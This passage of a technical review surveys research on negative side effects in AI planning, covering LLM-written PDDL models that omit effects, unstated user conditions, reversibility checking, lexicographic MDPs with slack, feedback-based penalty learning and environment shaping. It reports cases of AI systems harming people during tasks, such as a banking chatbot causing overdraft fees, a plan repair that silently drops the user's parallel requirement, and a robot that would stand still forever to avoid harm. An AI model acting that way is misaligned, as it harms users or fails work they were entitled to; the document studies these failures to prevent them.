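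The language models had mostly understood the descriptions. When they wrote input for a scheduling program that needs only one entry per ordering, they preserved more than 99 per cent of the orderings and all the goals. In a further test, they listed the steps, durations and orderings, and an ordinary program converted the list to PDDL. This raised the share of correct plans from 0.1 to 79.3 per cent. Such a conversion would not add anything missing from the description, such as a rug that nobody mentioned.

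These omissions leave part of the task undone rather than changing something outside it. But they show that a planner's success is weak evidence that its model is complete. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence of this from a game where an agent opens doors to look for a coin. Of ten action models that OpenAI's o3-mini had written during successful runs, only three were complete. Five lacked a parameter in the action for opening doors, and two left a fact about closed doors out of the action for moving. In later games, the complete models succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the incomplete ones 40 per cent.

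Gong and colleagues also examined 27 errors that had survived repair in failed runs of a household simulation. About a third were wrong preconditions or effects, which showed up when the simulator rejected an action, such as putting down an object the agent wasn't holding. A simulator of this kind doesn't report an error when an action succeeds but also dirties the floor.

Automatic repair of a generated model can also miss side effects. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use language models to revise a generated domain model when planners report problems such as an unreachable goal or a search timeout. The process stops as soon as any planner solves one sample problem. If the push action lacks the effect of moving the box, the loop continues because no plan reaches the goal. But a planner can still find a plan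 that pushes the box over the rug when the model omits the effect of dirtying it, so the repairs end with that effect still missing.

A stricter test compares the generated model with a correct one. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, take a set of plans P from the correct model and a set P′ from the generated one, and check each set in the other model:

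score = ½ × (share of P valid in the generated model + share of P′ valid in the correct model)

A low first share suggests that the generated model is too restrictive, and a low second share suggests that it is too permissive. With this kind of evaluation, followed by feedback and search, GPT-5-mini produced a correct model at least once for every domain tested.

This score can still be perfect when the generated model omits the effect on the rug. Suppose the correct push action deletes rug-clean, the generated one doesn't, and the goal is {box-at(L2)}. Every plan that works in one model also works in the other, so the generated model scores 1. If the goal also includes rug-clean, the direct route works only in the generated model. Counting only the two routes, the shares are 1 and ½, and the score drops to 0.75. The test detects a missing effect only if some goal or precondition depends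 on it, and such effects are the least likely to be side effects.

None of these studies measures how often a language model leaves out an effect unrelated to the task. Their standard planning domains are unlikely to reveal such omissions, because the reference models mostly describe what the tasks need. Asking another language model to review the generated domain may not help much. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a reviewing model was 55 per cent accurate, close to chance, at judging whether PDDL domains contained semantic errors, though much stronger models have appeared since.

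### Conditions that people forget to state

The person giving the instructions may also leave something out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. It has done what the user asked, but the fees are a side effect that arose because the user didn't say how or when to pay.

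To test whether language models can fill such gaps, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems in five standard domains and removed between one and five conditions from each goal. Each model received the remaining goal and the plan that the user expected, and had to list everything the user wanted. Depending on the domain, Qwen3.5-27B recovered between 44 and 75 per cent of the hidden conditions, and Gemma-4-26B between 30 and 49 per cent. Neither model asked a question first, but the prompt gave them little reason to because it requested an answer.

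When Sikes and Sreedharan prompted the models to ask questions, with another language model playing the user, Gemma recovered more hidden conditions in all five domains. In the blocks world it recovered 66 per cent of them, up from 33. Qwen did slightly worse in four of the five domains. The simulated user sometimes gave misleading answers, for instance that the incomplete list of goals was complete.

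Both models also invented conditions more often after asking. For one pair of otherwise identical prompts, the share of answers with extra conditions rose from 17 to 33 per cent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 per cent for Qwen. A planner that accepts an invented condition will change something to satisfy it, so a guess meant to prevent a side effect can cause one.

Requirements can also disappear when a plan is repaired. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wants two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel. The language model's first plan does this, but after a checking program reports a possible collision, the model may send the trucks one after the other. The program then reports no further problems because the new plan is safe and the trucks can carry it out.

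## Classifying side effects

Most remedies work only for some kinds of side effects. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint, for instance, lets a robot dirty a rug if it cleans the rug afterwards, but a smashed vase can't be restored. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, observability, frequency, stochasticity and exclusivity. Which remedies can work depends most on the first four.

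### Severity

Side effects range in severity from mild ones that people can largely ignore to safety-critical ones, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals. A safety-critical effect generally requires the operator to withdraw the system, redesign its model and test it thoroughly before using it again. A car that splashes pedestrians does some harm, but probably not enough for its maker to withdraw it.

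Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects lie in this middle range. A designer can address these by keeping the existing model and adding a penalty that the agent learns from feedback after deployment. This approach is unsuitable for safety-critical effects if the agent prioritizes its task, because the agent will then cause any harm it can't avoid with only a small loss in task performance.

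Their taxonomy leaves out system failures, but severity matters there too, because even a well-built household robot will sometimes drop things. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose that a robot should plan its movements so that such failures do less harm. The robot chooses a series of positions x₁, …, x_T that minimises

Σₜ [V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w × Σ P × S]

Here V is the cost of each movement and w is a weight. The inner sum covers every pair of a hazard (the robot's body, the object it carries or that object's contents) and a nearby person or thing. For each pair, P is the probability of harm if a failure happens at that moment, and S is its severity. Hot coffee has a higher S than iced water, so the robot should carry it further from people. A fixed no-go zone around each person would be the same for both drinks and might block routes the robot needs.

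Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated robot arm that had to place one object on top of another. They gave some of the objects on the table a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2. They estimated P from how far the carried object overlapped each thing beneath it, as seen from above. They then simulated four paths 60 times each, with a 25 per cent chance of a drop in each run:

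| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost (w = 1) | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

A planner using this formula would choose path 2, which did the most harm in simulation. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.2 would make it choose path 3, which did one fourteenth as much harm. But the predictions are unreliable. Path 1 was predicted to do slightly less harm than path 3 but did about eight times as much. With only about 15 drops expected per path, a few unlucky drops may explain part of the difference.

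The formula is also not yet part of a working planner. Nguyen and colleagues used it only to score paths produced by an ordinary planner. They set the severities by hand, but suggest that a model trained on images and text could estimate how fragile or valuable each object is.

### Reversibility

A side effect is reversible if the agent or someone else can undo it. Breaking a vase is irreversible, whatever the agent's skills. Marks on a wall are reversible, although the agent may need a person to repaint the wall. An agent can deal with a reversible effect afterwards, but it needs to prevent an irreversible one, for example by following a constraint or asking the user first.

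Planning researchers have studied when an agent can undo its actions. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, give the example of a shopping agent that picks up the wrong milk and later can't afford it. One way to recover is to go back to the point of the mistake and continue the original plan from there.

In one definition, A′ is a reverse action for A if, whenever A leads from a state S to a state S′, doing A′ in S′ always leads back to S. In one version of the blocks world, a robot can throw a block but can't be sure where it will land. Carrying the block back to its old place reverses the throw, wherever the block landed. But if the carrying action has to specify where the block is now, a reverse plan prepared in advance works only if the block landed in the expected place.

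Whether an action is reversible depends on what other actions the model contains. In one example, someone can put a puppy into water or dry it with a towel, but no action takes the puppy out of the water. Putting it in is therefore irreversible in this model, although in real life someone could take the puppy out.

Searching for a reverse plan differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown when the search begins. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), the same three researchers compile a library of reverse plans in advance, so the agent can quickly assemble one when something goes wrong.

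### Checking whether an agent can undo an action

Daum, Torralba and colleagues, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, call an action undoable if, from every reachable state in which it is possible, some sequence of further actions leads back to that state. Trying every state separately would take far too long, so they turn the question into a contingent planning problem, in which a plan can include observations and branch on what the agent sees:

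1. The planner starts just after the action. It knows the facts that the action's preconditions and effects determine, but not the others.
2. For each fact that the action doesn't touch, the program keeps track of whether the undo plan has changed it.
3. If the action overwrites a fact whose earlier value is unknown, the program creates a separate problem for each possible earlier value.
4. The goal is to restore the earlier state exactly.

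Suppose the robot in the rug example can also vacuum, and its model correctly states that push(L1, R) deletes rug-clean. The rug is dirty after the push whether or not it was clean before, so the program needs two undo plans. If the rug was clean, the robot pushes the box back to L1 and vacuums. If the rug was already dirty, the robot only pushes the box back, because vacuuming would leave the rug cleaner than it was.

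The agent often doesn't need to return to exactly the same state, so Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property. An action is rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state in which everything that was true before the action is true again, even if other facts have also become true. Such a state is at least as good as the original for a planner whose goals and preconditions never require a fact to be false.

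Rectifiability is a poor test for side effects because it allows extra facts to remain, and people may object to those facts. If the modeller had used a fluent called rug-dirty instead of rug-clean, the push would make rug-dirty true and delete nothing about the rug. The push would then be rectifiable without any vacuuming. Exact undoability is safer because it doesn't depend on which of the two fluents the modeller chose.

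Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability on 35 domains from planning competitions. In nine of them, a simple check showed that a single further action could make up for any action. In the other domains, the planner found most of the undo plans in less than a second and proved that many actions were not rectifiable. These included every push it tested in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. However, a negative result can be a false alarm, because the state in which the action can't be put right may never arise.

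The program also checked a model of 35 operations in Amazon's cloud computing service. Some of these operations restart a server, which may overwrite settings that an administrator can't restore. In about 15 seconds, the program correctly classified every operation as undoable or not. The only one that could not be undone was creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically.

A planner can use such results to restrict irreversible actions without banning them. Daum and colleagues mention a spacecraft controller that could take irreversible actions only to repair failures.

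*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether an action is reversible is, in general, at least as hard as planning. It also shows that looking only for fairly short reverse plans is harder than looking for ordinary plans of similar length. The paper calls an action uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan works whatever the state was beforehand. Pushing the box onto the rug is not uniformly reversible, because the rug ends up dirty whether it was clean or dirty before, and no single plan can restore both states.

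Two later papers, *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) and *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues), extend these results:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reverse an action with a definite outcome? | PSPACE-complete, like planning itself |
| If the outcome is uncertain, might the agent be able to reverse it? | PSPACE-complete |
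| If the outcome is uncertain, can the agent be sure of reversing it? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is a general action such as push(x, y) reversible for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is it reversible for any set of objects, in all states that meet an arbitrary logical condition? | undecidable |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. No program can answer every instance of an undecidable question.

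All of these checks apply to the model, so if the model has no fluent for the rug, the push counts as undone once the robot moves the box back. The checks also leave out help from other people unless the modeller includes their actions. Damage to a wall that a decorator could repaint is therefore reversible in the taxonomy but may be irreversible for the planner.

### Avoidability

A side effect is avoidable if the agent can complete its task without causing it. If every road to the destination has puddles, driving through puddles is unavoidable. Prohibitions such as dont-disturb work well for avoidable effects, but if an effect is unavoidable, they leave the agent with no plan. The user then has to give up the task or accept some harm, perhaps limiting it by allowing the agent some slack on the task. Someone may also be able to change the surroundings to make the effect avoidable.

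Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users who learn that a side effect is unavoidable may accept the system as it is. They argue that in that case, the side effect doesn't show that the agent's objective conflicts with the user's values.

The definition doesn't consider how much effort it takes to avoid a side effect. If the only way round the rug is a detour of three hundred pushes, dirtying the rug still counts as avoidable, but few owners would want the robot to take the detour. Avoidability can also change even if the effect stays the same. If a sofa blocks the detour, dirtying the rug becomes unavoidable, and if the robot then learns to wrap the box, it becomes avoidable again.

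### Observability

An agent may observe a side effect, or the conditions that trigger it, fully, partly or not at all. This generally depends on its sensors and what its description of the state includes. If a person provides feedback, the agent may need to observe only the conditions. A robot that can recognise a rug can learn not to push boxes over it, even if the robot can't see dirt.

Without feedback, the agent has to both observe the effect and recognise that it is unwanted. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't try to avoid making more, because it doesn't know that anyone minds. Minimising predicted changes might help this robot, but a better camera wouldn't.

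### Frequency, stochasticity and exclusivity

A side effect that is rare overall can still be common for some users. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars that swerve left and right to locate their lane. The swerving is especially likely to startle drivers on hilly, winding roads, so a driver who lives in the mountains might experience this every day.

Stochasticity concerns whether an effect always follows from certain conditions or only sometimes does. For example, a robot that slips while pushing a box might scratch the wall one time in five.

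Exclusivity concerns whether the side effect stops the agent from completing its task. The problem was obvious when seagulls in Boston brought self-driving cars to a halt. If an agent dirties a rug while delivering a box, the side effect is easier to miss because the box still arrives.

Saisubramanian and colleagues use the taxonomy to compare ten methods for avoiding side effects, published between 2017 and 2021. Eight deal with deterministic effects and six with frequent ones, but none specifically targets rare or probabilistic effects, such as an occasional scratch on the wall.

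### Classifying two examples

One of the real incidents that Saisubramanian and colleagues cite involved a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida. It ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The taxonomy might classify this incident and the dirtied rug as follows:

| Property | Box pushed over the rug | Vacuum cleaner in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild for a doormat, worse for an heirloom | significant, but not safety-critical |
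| Reversibility | reversible if someone can clean the rug | mostly reversible, with a lot of human help |
| Avoidability | avoidable, because there is a detour | avoidable if the robot can go round the mess |
| Frequency | common in a home full of rugs | rare overall, more likely in homes with pets |
| Stochasticity | deterministic, because every push onto the rug dirties it | close to deterministic once the robot drives through the mess |
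| Observability | unobserved if the robot can't detect dirt | probably unobserved |
| Exclusivity | does not prevent the task | depends on how one defines the task |

The last entry is hard to classify because the robot's task was to remove dirt. If success means covering the whole floor, the robot may have completed its task. By the owner's standard, it made the floor dirtier, so the mess was a task failure as well as a side effect.

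Most of the other entries depend on the owner, the home or the robot. The same effect can belong in different categories in two houses, so a manufacturer can't fill in such a table once for all its customers.

Saisubramanian and colleagues have also created a public repository where AI researchers can report new incidents. They want it to give a better idea of how prevalent side effects are and to supply common test cases. It is better suited to supplying test cases. Voluntary reports can reveal kinds of harm that designers had not thought of, but they are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs, because people rarely report tasks completed without side effects.

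## Putting the task first and side effects second

In 2020, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a method for handling side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, such as a dirty rug, and they described it in full in 2022. The robot's primary objective is its assigned task, and reducing side effects comes second. The owner can also allow some slack, which is the largest loss on the task that the robot may accept to cause fewer side effects.

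### Solving objectives in order

The method uses a lexicographic MDP, which has several reward functions ranked by importance. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under a strict ordering, a robot would consider the rug only when choosing between equally fast routes, so it would dirty the rug to save a single second.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, made the ordering less rigid by adding slack. Their algorithm deals with one objective at a time:

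1. It computes Q₁(s, a), the value for the first objective of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.
2. In each state, it removes the actions that are too much worse than the best one.
3. It finds the best policy for the second objective, using only the remaining actions.
4. If there are further objectives, it removes more actions in the same way before solving each one.

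In symbols, the actions available for objective i + 1 are

Aᵢ₊₁(s) = {a ∈ Aᵢ(s) : max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ}

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in Aᵢ(s). The number ηᵢ is the allowance for a single state. Wray and colleagues calculate it from the slack δᵢ and the discount factor γ:

ηᵢ = (1 − γ) × δᵢ

In the worst case, a policy uses the whole allowance η at every step, so its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ). Setting η = (1 − γ)δ makes this total exactly δ, so no policy can lose more than the slack.

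The order of the objectives can also depend on the state. In an example from Wray and colleagues, a car can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. While the driver is attentive, the planner minimises travel time, but allows up to ten seconds of extra travel time to favour roads where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it minimises the effort of driving instead. On a map of part of Boston, the resulting policy gave an attentive driver a fairly direct route and a tired driver a longer one on which the car mostly drove itself.

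### Learning a penalty from feedback

To apply this to side effects, the robot needs a reward function for the second objective, which it doesn't have when it first goes into service. Saisubramanian and colleagues obtain one in three steps:

1. The robot collects data about penalties, either from a person or by trying things out in a simulator.
2. A program learns to predict the penalty for any action in any state. It uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
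3. The robot plans again with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but with the learned penalty as its second objective.

Because of the second step, a person who objects to a few pushes over rugs doesn't have to object to all the others, as long as the robot's states distinguish rugs from bare floor.

The planner never adds the penalty to the original reward, so errors in the learned penalty can't corrupt the part of the model that the robot needs for its task, and nobody has to convert the cost of cleaning a rug into seconds of delivery time.

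### Estimating the slack

If the slack is too small, the robot may be unable to avoid the rug, and if it is very large, the robot may neglect its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the robot can avoid all side effects.

Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and crosses the rug, while the detour takes fourteen. Each step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The discounted cost of n steps is (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05, which gives about 8.03 for the direct route and 10.25 for the detour. The algorithm has eight lines:

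| Line | What the program does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the slack to infinity | ∞ |
| 2 | Finds the best value for the task, ignoring side effects | −8.03 |
| 3–4 | Disables every action that has a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero | no pushes over the rug |
| 5 | Checks whether the robot can still complete the task | yes, by the detour |
| 6 | If so, finds the best value without the disabled actions | −10.25 |
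| 7 | Sets the slack to the difference between the two values | 2.22 |
| 8 | Returns the slack | 2.22 |

If a sofa blocked the detour, the check in line 5 would fail and the slack would stay infinite. Someone would then have to choose the slack by hand, as they would if the estimated slack were more than they could tolerate.

The algorithm requires information about which actions have side effects, so the robot must learn the penalties before running it. If the robot hasn't learned about a second rug on the detour, the estimate may be too low.

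This slack also leaves the task with very little of its intended priority. A planner allowed to use all 2.22 will avoid every side effect, just as if someone had forbidden the actions. The task takes priority only if the owner sets a lower slack.

Another weakness, noted by Saisubramanian and colleagues, is that the planner uses all the slack even for a small improvement. In their example, a slack of 25 per cent leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50 per cent removes it. A planner allowed 50 per cent will use it all to remove that penalty, even though many owners would consider the improvement not worthwhile. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing users the results for several slack values and letting them choose.

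### Slack for one state and slack for the whole route

The estimate of 2.22 is the loss over a whole route, but with a slack of 2.22, the rule from Wray and colleagues allows a loss of only 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11, in each state.

Suppose the detour branches off at the start, and the robot can't turn back because it can push the box but not pull it. Turning into the detour then loses the full 2.22 at once, twenty times the allowance. The rule removes that action, so the robot crosses the rug even though the owner has accepted exactly that loss.

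The rule reserves most of the slack for losses at later steps, but the detour causes no later losses, because after the turn the robot takes the shortest way to the goal. Wray and colleagues note that one can relax the allowance in practice, but it would have to be 2.22 to permit the turn. An allowance of 2.22 in every state corresponds to a total slack of about 44, more than twice the discounted cost of 20 for a robot that never arrives. Standing still loses at most 1 in any state, so the relaxed rule would let the robot keep the rug clean by standing still forever.

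The alternative is to limit the loss over the whole route. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, define the best policy π for a task cost V₁ and a side-effect cost V₂ as the one that

minimises V₂(s₀) subject to V₁(s₀) − V₁*(s₀) ≤ δ

where s₀ is the initial state and V₁* is the lowest possible task cost. The detour satisfies this condition, because 10.25 − 8.03 is 2.22.

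According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that the policy from the per-state rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They proposed solving a series of constrained MDPs instead, in which the planner minimises one cost while keeping others below fixed limits. In the rug example, the planner would first find the lowest task cost, 8.03, and add the slack to get a limit of 10.25. It would then look for the policy with the smallest penalty among those whose task cost is within that limit.

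When the limit applies to the whole route, the best policy may be random. If the owner allows a slack of only 1.11, half of what the detour adds, the robot can stay within the limit on average by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the detour. A deterministic policy would have to cross the rug every time, and Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Halving the number of dirty crossings may be worthwhile in a warehouse that makes thousands of deliveries, but for a single rug in a living room it only delays the first stain.

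Solving constrained MDPs can also be slow, because the usual method considers every state. Miura and colleagues developed a search that considers only states that seem relevant. On search-and-rescue problems with around 88 million states, the search typically generated a few thousand states and solved most of the problems within an hour, while the usual method solved none. The search was sometimes slower on racetrack problems, where it could rule out fewer states.

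### The box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their feedback method on simulated box-pushing and driving, with five maps of 15 × 15 cells for each. In the driving problems, each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if there are pedestrians nearby. They averaged the results over 100 runs and compared several types of feedback:

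| Feedback | What the robot learns from | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | a yes or no, with "no" for any side effect | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | a yes or no, with "no" only for severe side effects | worse, because the robot did not learn about mild ones |
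| Corrections | a person who interrupts and names a better action | good results with few samples |
| Demonstrations | differences between its own policy and a person's | not always an improvement, even with more data |
| Exploration | penalties for its own actions in a simulator | good results after a reasonable number of episodes |

Corrections require constant supervision, while demonstrations are easier to give but provide no information about states the person never visits. Exploration worked whether the robot tried random actions 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. In each case it mostly saw states close to its original route, but those were also the states that mattered for its task.

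When side effects were unavoidable, the algorithm for estimating slack could not give a finite value. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15 per cent of the expected task cost instead, because the estimates for avoidable side effects had usually been within that range. Strict approval worked less well in these cases, because a robot can't tell which route does the least harm if every option is rejected. In separate tests on avoidable side effects, raising the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of its estimated value tended to reduce the penalties, with little effect on task cost.

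They used three baselines. One robot had a perfect model of the penalties and another ignored side effects altogether. The last was a modified version of relative reachability, an AI safety method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. The original method makes assumptions that don't hold in these problems, so Saisubramanian and colleagues replaced its measure of change with penalties learned from random queries. The modified robot maximised

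task reward − β × learned penalty

with β = 0.8, the best of the values they tried in training. It performed poorly however many queries it made. With a perfect model of the penalties, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result.

This comparison suggests that a weighted sum performs worse than an ordering when the learned penalties contain errors. But it tests only one weight on two small domains, and the person giving feedback never makes a mistake. It also reveals little about relative reachability, because the modified robot no longer measures which states it can reach.

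### Choosing where and how to ask

Random queries waste a person's time on actions that have nothing to do with rugs. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose both the states to ask about and the type of feedback. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

1. It divides the states into groups with similar features, such as rug and bare floor.
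2. It takes more states from the groups where recent answers differed most from what it had predicted.
3. It chooses a type of feedback and asks about those states.
4. It retrains its model of side effects on all the answers so far.

To measure the differences in step 2, the robot uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For step 3, it scores each type of feedback f as

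ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer, C is the effort required, and V is the mismatch that remained between the answers and the robot's model after the robot last learned from that type of feedback. The second part of the formula is a bonus for types the robot has seldom received, where t is the current round, n is how often it has received that type, and ε is a small constant. A robot might therefore ask for a few laborious corrections and then many quick approvals.

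In four simulated domains, this approach reduced penalties at least as well as the alternatives. Its effect on the task was less consistent. The table gives the average cost of completing the task:

| Robot | City navigation | Room with vases | Pushing a box | Freeway game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Knows all the penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |
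| Uses adaptive querying | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |

In the freeway game, a chicken crosses a busy road and loses ground whenever a car hits it, so avoiding the side effect also helps with the task. Elsewhere, the robot had to give up some task performance to avoid side effects. Anand and Saisubramanian's method raised the cost by 75 per cent in the room with vases, although they conclude that it doesn't affect the task substantially. Their planner adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weights, so it has no slack to limit how much task performance is lost.

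All the feedback came from simulations or existing recordings of people playing the game. The robot also needs to know in advance how much effort each type of feedback takes and how likely the person is to give it.

### Compared with weights and hard constraints

In the room with vases, an owner might prefer slack to a weight because they can understand "at most 15 per cent slower", whereas the effect of a weight on delivery times is hard to predict. Miura and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum lets existing planners for ordinary MDPs solve the problem if people know exactly how much one objective is worth in terms of another.

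The two approaches can also choose different routes. Ignoring discounting, suppose a robot has three options:

| Route | Steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 | 10 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 13 | 6 |
| Round the rug | 14 | 0 |

With a slack of 3 steps, the robot crosses the corner. No weighted sum would rank that route first, because a unit of penalty would have to be worth more than 0.75 steps for the corner to beat the straight route, and less than about 0.17 steps for it to beat the clean route. The ordering gives the right answer if the box has to arrive within 13 steps. If 13 was only a rough guess, the weighted sum is better, because one more step would keep the whole rug clean.

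Wray and colleagues prove a related result for orderings that vary between states. In their example, a weighted sum would need weights of 1/3 and 2/3 to produce the right actions in two of the states, and the reverse in two others. Their algorithm usually took somewhat longer than a weighted sum, for example 16,219 seconds instead of 14,522 on a map of part of New York. A version for graphics processors took 526 seconds.

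More recently, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identified a condition under which no single reward function can represent someone's preferences, so two rewards in order of importance are needed. It also found that the best policies for such ordered rewards keep many desirable properties of ordinary MDPs, while those for constrained MDPs do not. For instance, a robot with a strict ordering never needs to choose its actions at random. Allowing slack over a whole route means solving constrained MDPs, so it probably sacrifices some of these properties.

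Hard constraints, such as locked features, protect the rug more firmly but may leave the robot with no plan at all. If the objectives are ordered instead, the robot can always do its task when the task is possible, and it causes as little harm as the slack permits. Miura and colleagues prove this assuming that some policy is certain to reach the goal and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite cost for the first objective.

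### When the harm is serious

For the same reason, the ordering is dangerous when a side effect could injure someone. If the detour needs a slack of 2.22 and the owner has allowed 2, the robot will take the direct route whether the penalty is 5 or 5 million. A weighted sum with a large enough penalty would make it take the detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore say that the order may have to change for safety-critical effects, so that the agent puts avoiding harm ahead of its task.

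Algorithms that can put side effects before the task already exist. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms that learn which policies maximise one reward and choose from among them a policy that maximises the next. The first reward could represent safety.

With the order reversed, however, a robot will stay where it is if every route does even slight harm, because not moving causes no side effects. Staying put is reasonable if the harm is an injury, but not if it is a little dirt on a doormat. The guarantee from Miura and colleagues also no longer applies, because failing to reach the goal carries no penalty under the first objective.

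### Different orders in different places

A robot could instead put avoiding harm first only where serious harm is possible. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car that should put pedestrians first in a busy city and travel time first on a motorway. Wray and colleagues had already allowed the order of objectives to vary between states, but had no systematic way to divide up the states or prevent conflicts between the resulting policies.

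Such conflicts can keep a robot from ever finishing. Suppose that in a corridor, where speed comes first, the best route leads through a room with a rug. In the room, where the rug comes first, the best route leads back through the corridor. A robot that follows both policies will go back and forth forever. Rustagi and colleagues prevent this as follows:

1. The program computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere.
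2. It combines these policies, using in each state the action for that state's context.
3. It checks whether the robot can reach the goal from every state.
4. If not, it finds the least important context involved in the conflict. It recomputes the policies for that context and any less important ones, while keeping the others fixed.
5. If the conflict remains, it includes the next most important context and tries again.

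They tested this on an underwater robot that collects samples near coral, a warehouse robot and a taxi. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lexicographic method, one context after another | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Neural network with a weight for each objective | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Separate policies, conflicts left in | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
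| Separate policies, conflicts resolved | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but with contexts learned from examples | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

Some other methods did better on single objectives, but the method with known contexts and resolved conflicts did best when each method was judged by its weakest objective. In a mock warehouse, a small wheeled robot using this method delivered its load, but it failed to reach the goal when the conflicts were left unresolved.

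The last row of the table is closer to what a household robot would face, because nobody will label every spot in a home. The program inferred the contexts from ten routes by a simulated expert, and in the taxi problems it often got them wrong. Its taxi policies contained no conflicts in the strict sense, since the taxi always had some chance of arriving, but more than a third of the runs failed. Rustagi and colleagues expect more examples to help. They also acknowledge that deciding which objective comes first in which place is partly an ethical question, and that the answer often depends on experts' subjective judgement.

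## Changing the environment instead of the agent

The owner of a box-pushing robot can also protect a rug by covering it with a plastic sheet. The robot keeps the same model, objective and route, and the rug stays clean. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) call this environment shaping, which means making modest changes to the surroundings so that an agent's usual behaviour has fewer side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues extended the work in 2022.

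The robot doesn't have to learn anything. To learn from feedback, it would need states that distinguish rugs from bare floor, and if rugs covered the whole floor, there would be no clean route to learn. Revising its model might also mean taking it out of service and testing it again. In the first version of the rug example, the model wrongly predicted that rug-clean would still hold after the push, and the sheet makes that prediction true.

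### The actor and the designer

The robot is the actor. It plans with an MDP and knows nothing about its side effects. The designer, usually the robot's user, knows about the side effects and can change the surroundings, but doesn't know the robot's model. The two share a configuration file, such as a map, which the designer edits and the robot uses to plan. The problem has six further parts:

- E₀ is the initial environment.
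- Ω is a finite set of permitted modifications, including doing nothing. One modification can combine several steps, such as moving a table and removing a rug, but none may change the robot's starting point or goal.
- C(E, ω) is the cost of making modification ω in environment E.
- R(π, E) is the penalty for the side effects of policy π in environment E.
- δ_D is the designer's tolerance, the largest penalty that they will accept without changing anything.
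- δ_A is the actor's slack, the most that it may lose on its task compared with the best it could do in E₀.

If the penalty exceeds the tolerance, the designer looks for the modification with the highest utility:

U(ω) = R(π, E) − R(π, E′) − C(E, ω)

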